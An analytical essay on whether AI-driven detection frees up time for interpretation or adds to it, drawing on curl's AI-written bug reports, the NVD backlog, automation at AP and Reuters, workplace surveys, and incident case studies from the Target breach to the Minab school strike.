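"Higher quality reports take more time", Stenberg told an audience in October. Assessing each one takes hours or days, while the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. Maintainers can dismiss an invented report as soon as they find that the function it describes does not exist, but they have to read, reproduce and understand a credible one before they can say whether it describes a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or documented behaviour.

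To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose a worthless report takes 15 minutes to handle, a credible but mistaken one an hour, an ordinary bug two hours, and a vulnerability ten hours, including the patch and the public notice.

| Type of report | Poor batch of 20 | Hours | Good batch of 20 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless | 17 | 4.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Credible but mistaken | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
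| Ordinary bug | 2 | 4 | 9 | 18 |
| Vulnerability | 1 | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Total | 20 | 18.25 | 20 | 56 |

The good batch takes three times as long as the poor one. If the number of reports also doubles, the work grows sixfold. In Naito's terms, better sensing has raised both the number of items and the staff time each one needs.

Checking also takes time because AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines and often repeat themselves, and because several people run the same tools and send in the same flaw. When curl publishes a fix, researchers point AI at it to look for similar mistakes nearby, so each fix can bring in new reports. The team can't discard reports of minor flaws, because the CVE system has an appeals process and somebody else would issue a CVE number. Pretending that a real flaw doesn't exist would also betray curl's users, as Stenberg (2026) argues in *ignore the slop*.

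Anthropic's new service, OSS Scanner, searches a project's code at the maintainers' request and leaves the checking to them. On 5 November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from it in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the curl team judged five to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 to be ordinary bugs, and three not to be bugs. The remaining claim had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the flaw it described. Nearly two weeks later, 11 of the bugs were still waiting for a fix.

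Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) pointed to a real problem, and 11% were vulnerabilities. The 91% is almost the same as the 90.6% that Anthropic reported in May for its serious findings, but the 11% bothered the maintainers. The comparison is a little unfair to the scanner, because curl had just raised its bar. Stenberg found the reports good but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities", and was considering whether to stay in the programme.

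Leaving would have a drawback, because nobody can know which reports matter before reading them. In September an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner reported one of the worst curl flaws in years, which in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The curl team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

Stenberg also quoted an estimate by the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, which would cost $128,000 to check at half an hour of an engineer's time each. The total depends heavily on that half hour, but even at one minute per finding, checking would cost more than 13 times as much as scanning. This supports Simon's point about who pays for information.

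### The National Vulnerability Database gives up full coverage

National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) staff who run the US National Vulnerability Database do a later part of the interpretation. They add details to published CVEs, such as severity scores and lists of affected products. Security teams use these details to decide what to patch first.

According to NIST (2026), submissions of catalogued software flaws (CVEs) rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, or about 29% a year. Staff added details to nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear a backlog that began in early 2024. At 29% annual growth, submissions would rise another 45% in less than a year and a half, matching the increase in staff output.

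On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to cover every CVE. It now prioritises those that meet certain criteria and labels the rest "lowest priority", with no scheduled date. Flaws that attackers are known to have exploited have always come first. NIST moved unprocessed entries published before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, and it no longer routinely writes its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to process a particular entry.

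This rule sets out which true findings NIST will leave unexamined, and NIST admits that it may miss some high-impact flaws. Users can at least see which entries nobody has examined. But each organisation that runs the affected software may now have to judge a flaw for itself, when one analyst used to score it for everybody.

### How much of the surge comes from AI

AI flaw-finding probably had little to do with NIST's decision. Most of the growth in submissions came before 2026, and the backlog began before models could find serious flaws on their own. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier, close to the existing trend. The new rules took effect eight days after Project Glasswing began.

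Later data show signs of an AI effect. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute, counted CVEs from 21 large software organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Linux. In June the number rated high or critical was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch is almost certain that easier discovery caused some of the increase, but says greater interest in looking for bugs may also have contributed.

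VulnCheck's count suggests a much smaller share. The firm could attribute 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published so far in 2026. This is a minimum for AI's contribution, because it leaves out flaws that people found with other companies' models or without crediting Anthropic. Stenberg, by contrast, believes AI had some part in all of the hundreds of reports curl received in recent months. That overstates AI's share of discovery, because some reporters may have found the flaw themselves and used AI only to write it up. The true share for all software lies somewhere between these two estimates.

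### Organisations that kept up

Some organisations patched flaws about as fast as AI found them, and most of these were searching their own code. In May Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes. Within three weeks customers had used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, compared with 97 patches in the open-source scan. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually wait for volunteers. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

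Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, accepted outside help in finding flaws and still kept pace with fixing them. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity. Mozilla later found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities for a single version of the browser while testing Mythos Preview.

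The most likely explanation is that one organisation paid for both the search and the repair. A company that scans its own code can see when its engineers fall behind on fixes and scan less often. Its engineers also know the code and do not need to negotiate with a stranger. At curl, AI saved time for the people who sent the reports but added work for the maintainers. The two groups do not share a time budget, so the saved hours could hardly be reallocated.

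These success stories come from companies that sell the models or had early access to them. They count patches but give no figures for the hours engineers spent on each flaw or the other work they put off. The tempo prediction would also lead us to expect that a team with enough staff would fix ten times as many flaws. A count of verified flaws does not show that anyone fixed them. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, but the number patched is unknown.

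### Checking before sending

Outsiders can also check their findings themselves before they send them. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, and its owner Microsoft tried this in a pilot called Codename MDASH. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that the pilot turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked, private reports for six projects.

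The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) describes how a Microsoft model scanned open-source code and GitHub's security staff removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed by hand that each problem was real and worked out a fix before anyone contacted the maintainers. They spent about two days on each project. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached an official release.

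The pilot's fix rate of 56% is far above the 12% for Anthropic's reports, but the two groups of projects differ. All six in the pilot already received money from a GitHub fund for open-source security, and 99 reports are few enough for maintainers to give each one attention. The pilot had no comparison group that received unchecked reports.

If the two days were one person's work, the checking took about an hour per report. If all seven researchers worked on every project, it took about seven hours. A maintainer of ImageMagick, one of the six projects, said that reading and understanding an ordinary security report took 30 minutes to an hour. The senders therefore spent at least as much time as they saved maintainers on reading, though they also did work on the fix that the maintainers would otherwise have done. Checking reports before sending them moves the work to people whose employer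 pays for it and who can stop scanning when they fall behind, but it does not reduce the total much.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the work in Anthropic's queue. The 31,590 candidates that outside firms had not reviewed by November would need about 18 working years at one hour each, and more than 120 at seven hours each. A large AI company could pay for the smaller workload, but the larger one would be hard to staff because few people have the skill. With OSS Scanner, Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction from the pilot, towards letting willing maintainers check for themselves. Stenberg does not hold this against the company. The curl project had asked for the scan, and other people with similar tools would probably have sent the same findings one by one.

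Senders can also shorten maintainers' work without doing all of it. Stenberg asks them for a short opening paragraph written by a person, a program that triggers the flaw, and a patch, even an imperfect one. Writing such a program used to be difficult, but with AI it takes a prompt or two, and having one saves maintainers some time interpreting reports. Patches are of limited help because a maintainer still has to judge them. According to its *Issues found*, the security firm Trail of Bits had reported 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 of them, and another 213 fixes were still open.

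Money could buy more checking hours, but most of what Anthropic has offered open-source projects is credits for using Claude. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* mentions $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organisations and a new fund of $35 million in credits. Projects can use the credits for AI help with sorting reports and drafting patches, but not to pay a volunteer to take a day off work.

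EconoTimes reports that from January 2027 Anthropic plans to give maintainers 30 days for high and critical flaws, instead of the usual 90. There is a good reason to shorten the deadline, since attackers with similar models could find the same flaws while a patch is pending. But a maintainer who spends two weeks on each patch, one at a time, can finish six in 90 days and only two in 30.

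## Surveys and fieldwork on where saved time goes

Patch counts and incident times do not show what people do with the hours AI saves them, but researchers can find out by asking staff or watching them work. They have done both in newsrooms, where managers have promised for more than a decade that automation would leave more time for journalism. Staff accounts are less exact than logs, but they cover things logs leave out, such as new chores and the feeling of having no time to think.

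### Earnings stories at the Associated Press

AP began automating its earnings stories in July 2014. According to the trade-press report *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold*, output rose from about 300 stories a quarter to 3,700. Each story covers one company's results, so AP was covering roughly twelve times as many companies.

The same report puts the staff time freed by automation at 20%. The 20% figure that Philana Patterson, the editor in charge of the rollout, gave to White covers only the time staff used to spend on earnings reports. If those reports took up a tenth of the business desk's hours, for example, automation freed up 2% of the desk's time.

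Even 20% seems low, because software had taken over the writing that used to fill those hours. Perhaps reporters still covered earnings, but differently. Ferrara had told Colford that they would interpret the numbers, report what executives said on earnings calls and look for trends. If they did, the 20% figure understates how much time AP moved into interpretation. Some of the time probably also went on checking the automated stories and adding features to them, but AP published no breakdown.

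Patterson named investigative and explanatory reporting as uses for the hours that AP did free, which fits the reallocation prediction. She also said AP was reorganising its coverage of breaking business news around social media and material from the public, and wanted to break more stories than its competitors. Following social media is a form of sensing, so some of the time saved on writing probably went into noticing more news sooner.

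### How much time Reuters Tracer gains

Thomson Reuters built software for this kind of monitoring. Liu, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2017) describe in *Reuters Tracer* how the system, which they helped to develop, finds news on Twitter (now X). Every day it processes more than 12 million posts, about 2% of the total, and discards 78% of them as noise, such as spam and chit-chat. When three posts have similar content, the software treats them as a possible event. It then estimates whether the event is newsworthy and whether it is true, and picks one of the posts as a headline.

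The researchers measured Tracer's speed on 66 major stories from December 2015 to February 2017, comparing when it first detected each one with the first report from six large news organisations, including Reuters itself. Tracer led by 27 minutes on average when the event was unexpected, and by 53 minutes when the first post came from a local source such as a fire department. It had no lead on expected news, such as election results, because reporters were already waiting for it.

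The comparison leaves out false leads, because the researchers chose the stories after they had become news. In a separate test on events that no news agency had yet reported, only 58% of those Tracer rated as major news deserved the rating, and it missed nearly half of the events that deserved it. Journalists therefore have to check many minor events to gain the 27 minutes.

Whether Tracer saves journalists' attention or uses it up depends heavily on how its output is filtered. During one week in August 2017, it flagged an average of 6,695 potentially newsworthy events a day. Spending one minute on each event would take 112 hours a day, or 14 eight-hour shifts. Reuters had about 2,500 journalists, who sent in 3,360 alerts a day through their own channels and published 255 stories. Journalists can filter the list by topic, size and other criteria, and Thomson Reuters also built a feed that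 covers only disasters and similar emergencies. That feed produced about 101 headlines a day. Two Reuters editors judged that half of them deserved a story, whereas the company had asked for only one in five.

A head start also gives people, or software, time to verify a report before competitors publish it. During the mass shooting in Las Vegas in October 2017, Tracer picked up a witness's post at 1:22 a.m. The disaster feed held the story for 17 minutes, until the software had enough evidence that it was true, and released it at 1:39. Reuters sent its own alert ten minutes later, at 1:49.

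An advantage like this lasts only while competitors lack similar tools. Pablo Boczkowski's *News at Work* (2010) draws on fieldwork in Buenos Aires newsrooms, done after online publishing had made it easy to follow rivals all day. Journalists constantly monitored and imitated one another, and their coverage of hard news became more alike. The fieldwork covered only a few newsrooms in one city, but the same could plausibly happen elsewhere. If editors can see at once what their rivals have, they may spend the time they save on matching it.

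### What British journalists report

For *AI Adoption by UK Journalists and their Newsrooms*, Thurman, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Fletcher (2025) surveyed a broadly representative sample of 1,004 journalists between August and November 2024. They asked how often the journalists used AI, and whether they did too much or too little "low-level" work, such as cleaning data and transcribing, and "complex and creative" work, such as investigations and in-depth interviews.

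| Use of AI at work | Journalists | Low-level tasks too often | Complex tasks about right | Complex tasks too often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 293 | 37% | 66% | 6% |
| Less than once a month | 130 | 36% | 55% | 11% |
| 1 to 3 times a month | 134 | 48% | 54% | 9% |
| 1 to 4 times a week | 201 | 50% | 56% | 15% |
| Daily | 96 | 59% | 55% | 13% |

Journalists who used AI daily complained most about routine work, although they should have complained least if AI were freeing them from it. The gap of 22 percentage points between daily users and non-users is about twice the margin of error for groups of this size. Daily users were also no more satisfied with their time for complex work, but the 11-point gap there is only about as large as the margin of error. Similar shares of daily users (31%) and non-users (29%) wanted more complex work, so a shortage of it does not explain that gap. More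 of the difference comes from journalists who thought they already did too much complex work, though only about a dozen daily users said this.

Thurman and colleagues offer two explanations for the complaints about routine work. AI may create new low-level tasks, such as cleaning data, writing prompts and checking output, or journalists who already have too many such tasks may turn to AI for relief. Either would lead the heaviest AI users to report the most routine work, as they do in the table. The researchers questioned each person only once, so they cannot tell whether the routine work or the AI use came first. A journalist whose transcription work fell from ten hours a week to five might still call it too much.

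Other differences between AI users and non-users could also contribute. Among journalists who worked in a single format, 48% used AI at least once a month, compared with 62% of those who worked in five or more. Journalists who work in more formats may have more routine work whether or not they use AI. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to survey the same journalists before and after they start using AI, or give a tool to some desks months before others.

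In *Gulf between AI journalism hype and concerns at the coalface revealed*, published in the trade publication Press Gazette, Ponsford (2025) reads the results as suggesting that the opposite of the promise is true, which goes further than the data allow. Thurman is more careful in the same article, saying that AI "may be adding chores, as well as removing them".

The survey is also weak evidence about faster sensing. Transcription was the most common use of AI, and about 80% of respondents had never used it for monitoring the media or detecting events, so the results mostly concern tools that process material journalists already have. The tools of autumn 2024 were much less capable than today's.

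### Researchers inside AP and BBC projects

The Journalist's Resource's *AI in the newsroom* summarises papers by two research teams that followed AI projects at AP and the BBC for months. Between March and October 2023, Nadja Schaetz and Anna Schjøtt observed dozens of online meetings in an AP programme that built AI tools with five local American newsrooms.

Several of the tools automated monitoring or triage. El Vocero, a newspaper in Puerto Rico, got a program that turned official hurricane updates into weather alerts. Before that, a journalist had kept refreshing the National Hurricane Center's web page, which was updated every three hours. Michigan Radio, which already had an app that transcribed city council meetings, got better transcripts and an alert whenever a chosen word came up. A television station in Pennsylvania used AI to sort story pitches from its email.

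Some participants said the tools had freed time for "original journalism" and reduced burnout. Newsrooms in the programme also questioned whether the tools would free up resources, because people still had to oversee them. At a television station in San Antonio, for example, a person had to correct each automatic transcript of a press conference before AI could summarise it. Staff at the Brainerd Dispatch in Minnesota wanted stories written from police logs, but the developers struggled with the different formats that agencies used and limited the tool to three of them.

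Aimee Rinehart, who helped run the programme, said the tools freed up some time but that AP had not rigorously measured it. She called the idea that AI gives journalists more time for journalism "marketing terminology" and said it "hasn't really been proven". Her job was to promote these tools, which makes the admission more credible. She expected small newsrooms to gain more, because they publish dozens of stories a week while a global agency publishes thousands a day.

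From 2020 to 2023, researchers worked with journalists at the BBC, interviewing more than a dozen of them and running workshops on AI. Most used ready-made tools and had little say in how those tools worked. Bronwyn Jones, one of the researchers, said participants saw the sessions as a break from the "hamster wheel" of production and a chance to reflect. Managers gave them this time by releasing them from their regular duties, without needing a tool to save hours first.

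### Small savings in eleven Danish occupations

Journalists are also one of the 11 occupations in a much larger Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025). It surveyed about 25,000 workers, including accountants, teachers and software developers, at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to payroll records. Users of AI chatbots reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working hours, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. A team that saves 2.8% of its hours can take on only about 3% more work before it uses up the saving.

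Of the workers who saved time, 80% moved it to other tasks and 25% spent it on the same task. Fewer than 10% took longer breaks or more leisure. Workers could give more than one answer, and the percentages are shares of workers, not of hours saved. The 25% come closest to the reallocation prediction, since they may have thought longer about each item, but they may also have produced more items. "Other tasks" could mean carrying out an investigation or clearing a backlog of email.

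Chatbots had also created new tasks for 8.4% of workers, including some who did not use them. A revised version of the paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), puts the share who moved time to other tasks at 85% and the share who spent more on the same task at about 30%. It reports that about 42% of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content with AI, 26% fitting AI into existing work, and 35% reviewing its output or dealing with ethics and compliance. (The shares add up to slightly more than 100%, probably because of rounding.) Many teachers reported that they now had to detect homework written by AI, and about one in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot had new work because of chatbots.

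New checking work would take up some of the saved hours before anyone could use them for interpretation. Employers influenced how much of it there was. About 18% of chatbot users had new tasks in workplaces that encouraged chatbots, bought them or trained staff to use them, compared with 8% where employers did none of this. Journalism was one of the fields where employers invested most, yet only 12.6% of the journalists who used chatbots said the tools made their work more satisfying, compared with 30.5% of software developers.

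Humlum and Vestergaard found no measurable change in pay or recorded hours in the payroll records, and they can rule out average effects larger than 2% in the two years after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Both predictions are compatible with this result, because they concern what people do within a working day of the same length.

### Work that grows without orders from above

The field study by Ranganathan and Ye shows how extra work can fill the saved time within the working day. One researcher spent two days a week at a technology company for eight months, and the team held more than 40 in-depth interviews with engineers, designers, researchers and others. The company paid for AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them. Employees still took on more work, often without being asked.

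Some of the extra work passed from one job to another. Product managers and designers began to write code because AI made it feel possible. Engineers then had to review and correct that code and coach the people who had produced it, often through informal messages that did not appear in any project plan. As with the open-source maintainers, AI made work easier for one group, and a different group had to check the result.

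Staff also sent prompts during lunch, in meetings or just before leaving their desks. As colleagues saw how fast others were working, everyone came to expect more speed. According to Woods's law of stretched systems, tempo rises mainly because leaders use up any slack they see. In this company the employees used it up themselves, and many enjoyed doing so. A manager who wants to protect time for interpretation would therefore have to do more than avoid raising targets.

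Ranganathan and Ye suggest that companies set rules, such as requiring a team to pause and hear at least one counterargument before a major decision. Software would hold non-urgent notifications and deliver them in batches. The researchers have not reported a test of these rules.

The study covered one company that had chosen to buy AI tools, had no comparison group, and did not measure how many hours people worked. Ye told Counts that the project began without a fixed hypothesis about whether AI reduces or increases work, which makes it less likely that the researchers found only what they were looking for. The Danish payroll data do not contradict the study, because recorded hours would not include a prompt sent over lunch. Danish chatbot users typically opened a chatbot only every third or fourth day, while some of the Americans ran several AI agents at once.

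### Security analysts and open-source maintainers

Interviews with security staff help explain why faster evidence-gathering may not free much of their time. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners in security operations centres and interviewed 21. Many of the alarms that analysts dismiss are what the researchers call benign triggers, where the detector correctly flags the behaviour it was built to detect, but that behaviour is legitimate in the organisation. An analyst needs local knowledge to recognise this, as with the students' network tunnels at the American university. AI can collect logs quickly, but it saves less time when the deciding fact is known to someone but not recorded.

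More recent surveys point to the same shortage of context. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) draws on answers from 444 practitioners and 69 senior executives. In its summary, SANS, which trains security staff, reports that practitioners complained of too many unconnected alerts and too little shared context to act on. Among leaders, 24% named the lack of an organisation-wide view as their biggest barrier, ahead of staff shortages. More detection of the same kind would not help either group much.

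Of these centres, 79% used AI tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. In the others, analysts probably decide for themselves when to use AI and what to do with any time it saves. The fieldwork at the technology company suggests that they would spend much of this time on additional tasks.

Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, cites the previous year's survey for the claim that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace with their alerts. The paper calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts to spend ten minutes on each. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) reports that fully staffed SOCs most commonly have two to ten people. Ten people working eight hours each could spend about a minute on each alert. Fuchs's arithmetic is correct, but it ignores triage, since no team would spend ten minutes on every alert.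 The company TandemTrace sponsored Fuchs's paper, which argues for teams that combine people and AI.

Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. In projects with more than 50 contributors, maintainers estimated that nearly a third of the code changes in their queues were "low quality or AI-generated", compared with a quarter across all projects. That category includes careful AI-assisted work, so the share that wastes maintainers' time is probably smaller. In large projects, burnout had overtaken code quality as the main worry. Having more reviewers did not solve the problem, because the largest projects also reported the fastest growth in submissions.

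Respondents who used AI said that it roughly halved the time they spent writing code and cut the time they spent reviewing it by more than 40%. If both figures are right and contributors use all the time they save to write more code, submissions would double. Each would take about 60% as long to review, so maintainers would spend about 20% more hours on review in total. Savings also shrank as tasks became harder, and about one in five developers said AI slowed them down on the most complex ones.

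Reviewing is only part of the maintainers' extra work. Most said AI makes it easier for newcomers to take part, but more thought new contributors now needed extra mentoring than thought they needed less. Zorz mentions curl as a sign that the problem can ease, although curl's better reports took longer to assess than the worthless ones had.

### Where people's accounts disagree with measurements

How much AI people say they use depends on how researchers ask. When Thurman and colleagues asked journalists a general question about using AI in their work, 36% said they never used it, but only 16% said so when the same survey listed 31 specific tasks. A list reminds people of tools they don't think of as AI, such as automatic transcription. General questions about how much time AI saves may therefore miss some of the savings.

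The Danish savings of 2.8% also look small beside the gains of more than 15% that controlled trials often find in the same occupations. Both figures could be right, because a tool that saves 30% of the time on a tenth of somebody's work saves only 3% overall. Trials usually test tasks that suit the tool, while Danish users found it useful only on some days and for some of their work. Even on days they used a chatbot, they reported saving only 6 to 7% of their hours. Humlum and Vestergaard add that trials tend to take place under good conditions. They found that workers saved more time where employers encouraged AI, with those in marketing and software development reporting savings of about 7%.

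Humlum and Vestergaard also cite research on Microsoft's Copilot which suggests that users overestimate the time they save. If the Danish workers did the same, they saved even less than 2.8%. Their answers about earnings are more reliable. Most said that AI had not changed their earnings, and their answers match the payroll records. Workers can see their earnings on a payslip, but to report how much time they saved, they have to imagine how long the task would have taken without the tool.

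Answers can also depend on when researchers ask. Ye told Counts that employees talked about momentum and new abilities when they described individual moments of working with AI, but that some said they felt busier and less able to switch off when they looked back on their work as a whole. A questionnaire given just after someone uses a tool might therefore get more positive answers than one given at the end of the week.

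Accounts also differ by rank. Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS* reports that 59% of leaders in the 2026 SANS survey said management pays close attention to hiring and keeping SOC staff, but only 32% of practitioners agreed. Contributors and maintainers disagree in a similar way. Six in ten developers told the Linux Foundation that they check AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it, which is hard to reconcile with what maintainers say about their queues. Careless contributors may be less likely to answer such a survey. A manager's report that AI has given staff more time to think is therefore worth checking with the staff.

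Logs alone would not settle these disagreements. Microsoft's records of faster incident closing, for example, do not show what the analysts did next. Surveys can cover that time, although the British and Danish results do not include how many minutes people spend interpreting one item. A newsroom or a SOC could collect that data at little expense by asking staff to keep a time diary for a week before a new tool arrives, and again six months and a year later. The later weeks matter most, because by then managers and staff have had time to fill the hours the tool freed.

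## Cases in which a warning was ignored or acted on too fast

Inquiries into disasters reconstruct single decisions, including how long people had and how they used the time. Four well-documented cases involve two kinds of failure. At the retailer Target and on a Boston hospital ward, people did not adequately interpret correct alerts. At the Los Angeles Times and in the American bombing of Iran, people acted on wrong information because nobody had interpreted it properly.

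### Target, 2013

In late 2013 thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target. Senate Commerce Committee staff reconstructed the theft from press reports and expert analyses in *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), before Target had finished its own examination.

The thieves entered Target's network on 12 November, apparently with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. By 30 November their software was running on most of its tills, and that day they installed a second program to send out the card details. A FireEye detection system raised an urgent alert, and raised more when the thieves updated the program around midnight on 2 December. Target's antivirus software had already flagged the same server around 28 November.

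Target's security team had to interpret these alerts. It had about two days between the first FireEye alert and 2 December, when the thieves began moving the data out. According to press reports, the team did not react. It had also not allowed FireEye to delete suspicious programs automatically. The theft continued until the Justice Department contacted Target on 12 December and the company removed most of the thieves' software three days later.

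Committee staff blamed the breach on the missed warnings, the contractor's weak security and the poor separation between parts of Target's network. But Target said in March 2014 that its team had evaluated some of the activity and decided it needed no immediate follow-up. If so, the team did interpret the alert but misjudged it.

More time would probably not have changed the outcome at Target, because two days is long enough to follow up an urgent alert, and FireEye's system had already identified the servers that would receive the data. It is more likely that the security team did not trust the alert. It had the generic name "malware.binary", and committee staff thought the team might have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms often. The team may also have lacked the authority to act. The Wall Street Journal reported that security staff had raised misgivings about the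 payment system before the attack, but it is unclear whether Target did anything about them.

### A heart patient in Boston, 2010

In January 2010 an 89-year-old heart patient died at Massachusetts General Hospital. His heart rate dropped over about 20 minutes before his heart stopped. The monitor detected the drop, and beeps sounded at the nurses' station while messages scrolled across signs in the hallway. Ten nurses were on duty, and none could recall hearing the beeps or seeing the messages. The louder crisis alarm on the bedside monitor was off.

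The Boston Globe reported that year that federal investigators blamed alarm fatigue. That fits the nurses' accounts, but investigators who arrive after a death cannot separate fatigue from the other demands on nurses, and those demands mattered more in the larger Philadelphia video study. Twenty minutes would have been enough for a nurse to reach the room, although nobody can know whether the patient would have survived. The design was more obviously at fault, because staff could silence the one alarm meant for this emergency. The hospital responded by disabling the off switch and giving nurses specific responsibility for alarms.

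Other hospitals had similar cases. According to the patient-safety organisation ECRI (2013), the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. Of these, 80 ended in death, 13 in permanent loss of function and five in extra care or a longer stay. Its *Sentinel Event Alert 50* lists problems such as alarms that sound alike, default settings that nobody changed, and failure to respond. Extra staff time would help mainly with failure to respond.

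### A 1925 earthquake reported in 2017

The Los Angeles Times has a program called Quakebot that turns earthquake notices from the US Geological Survey into short news stories. On 21 June 2017 it reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara. The earthquake had happened in 1925. Scientists were correcting its location in a database, and the survey's system sent out the correction as a new notice, dated 29 June 2025.

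The newspaper had to interpret the notice, and its only time pressure was the usual race to publish. The notice gave a date eight years in the future, which was reason enough to reject it. But an automated tweet announced the earthquake, which suggests that nobody read the text first. The newspaper deleted the tweet and explained the mistake, and the USGS traced the false notice to the database work.

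In March 2014 Ken Schwencke, the journalist who wrote Quakebot, felt an earthquake in Los Angeles, found a draft waiting and published it within about three minutes. He could act quickly because he had independent evidence of the earthquake. In 2017 the system needed a similar check before publication, either by a person, who could have read the date in a few seconds, or by a rule that rejects future dates. Such a rule uses no staff time, but it catches only the errors its programmer has thought of.

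### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media gave 182. The same day, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff plan strikes. That was ten times as many as had been possible before Maven, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Washington think tank CSIS.

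The faulty signal was an entry in a military database that listed the school as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The site had once been part of a base, but walls and separate entrances had since divided the two, and the school had a playground. Some analysts noticed this, but their information never reached the main targeting database, according to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which relies largely on Bloomberg's account of an unpublished Pentagon investigation. A letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) cites reports that one analyst raised concerns as early as 2019 and that the military kept revalidating the site as a target afterwards.

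Three sources told CNN that senior officers also received later messages warning that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026). Two of them said commanders ignored the messages for "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists. Minab therefore involved both failures, since people ignored correct warnings and then acted on a wrong record.

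Accounts differ on how long reviewers had. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that people would normally look over each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the windows for review are "exceedingly small". Both could be right, because reviewers may spend only a few minutes on each target during those 48 hours. If checking a target properly took an hour, 50 analysts could check 1,000 targets in two ten-hour days. Neither the number of available analysts nor the number of targets with outdated records is public.

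More time for the same kind of review might have achieved little, because the site had passed review for years and a reviewer who saw only the old information had little reason to doubt it. A different kind of check could have found the school quickly, since Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. The analysts' observations needed to reach the targeting database, and a warning about old intelligence needed to stop a strike until somebody had answered it. Commanders also set much of the deadline themselves, because the United States and Israel chose when to attack. They may have feared losing surprise, but they could have struck the recently checked targets first and left the others for later.

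Accounts differ on whether AI contributed to the error. In March officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources also blamed people. They argued that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this site was probably on a list compiled over decades. By September press accounts of the Pentagon investigation had changed. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) lists outdated intelligence, old satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting among the causes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

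These accounts are largely compatible. Analysts could have made the original mistake years earlier, and software that allowed ten times as many strikes could have left less time to catch it. That would be a clear example of the tempo prediction, but the evidence comes from anonymous officials describing a document that outsiders can't read.

The official findings were still unpublished on 26 November. Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of a standard damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible, Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage, a full review of the intelligence. A US official told Cohen that a separate, independent investigation had replaced it. The investigators submitted their findings in April to Central Command, which runs American operations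 in the region. The official said the delay since then was due to the need to examine failures going back years. One of Cohen's anonymous sources said the Pentagon was "in damage control", and President Trump has doubted that a conclusive report is possible.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Using AI to compare old and new images would move some of its capacity from planning strikes to interpreting images.

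### When time was not the shortage

| Case | Time available | A check that could have sufficed | What was probably lacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | About two days before data left | Following up one urgent alert | Trust in the alert, perhaps authority |
| Boston | About 20 minutes | A visit to the patient's room | An alarm that staff could not silence |
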